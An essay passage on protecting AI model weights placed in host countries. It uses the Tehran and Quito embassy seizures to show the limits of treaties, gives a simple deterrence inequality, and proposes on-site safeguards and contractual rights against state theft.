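A treaty doesn't physically stop soldiers from entering a building. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran had broken its obligations and had to release the hostages, but they were held for another eight months, until the two governments reached a deal. States at peace also break such promises, as Ecuador did in April 2024 when its police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president.

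Both breaches were public, and both cost the host state something. Copying weights may leave no such evidence. Suppose a copy is worth V to the host, the chance of discovery is p, and discovery would cost the host C in lost chips, investment and reputation. The promise deters a host that weighs only these factors if

p × C > V.

To deter a theft that has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed ten times the value of the model. A company can raise the chance of discovery with cameras, seals and its own staff on site, and can reduce the value of what might be stolen by sending only older models. The home state can increase the penalty. For example, G42's license exemption expires in April 2027, so the US government could respond to a theft by letting it lapse.

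A host state's promise protects the company better if it gives the company rights it can use before a breach is complete. An agreement could oblige the host to give notice before any entry, admit inspectors at short notice and let the company switch off its machines or move them out of the country. The company could then act as soon as the host refused any of these, without waiting for a court to decide whether the host had broken the treaty.
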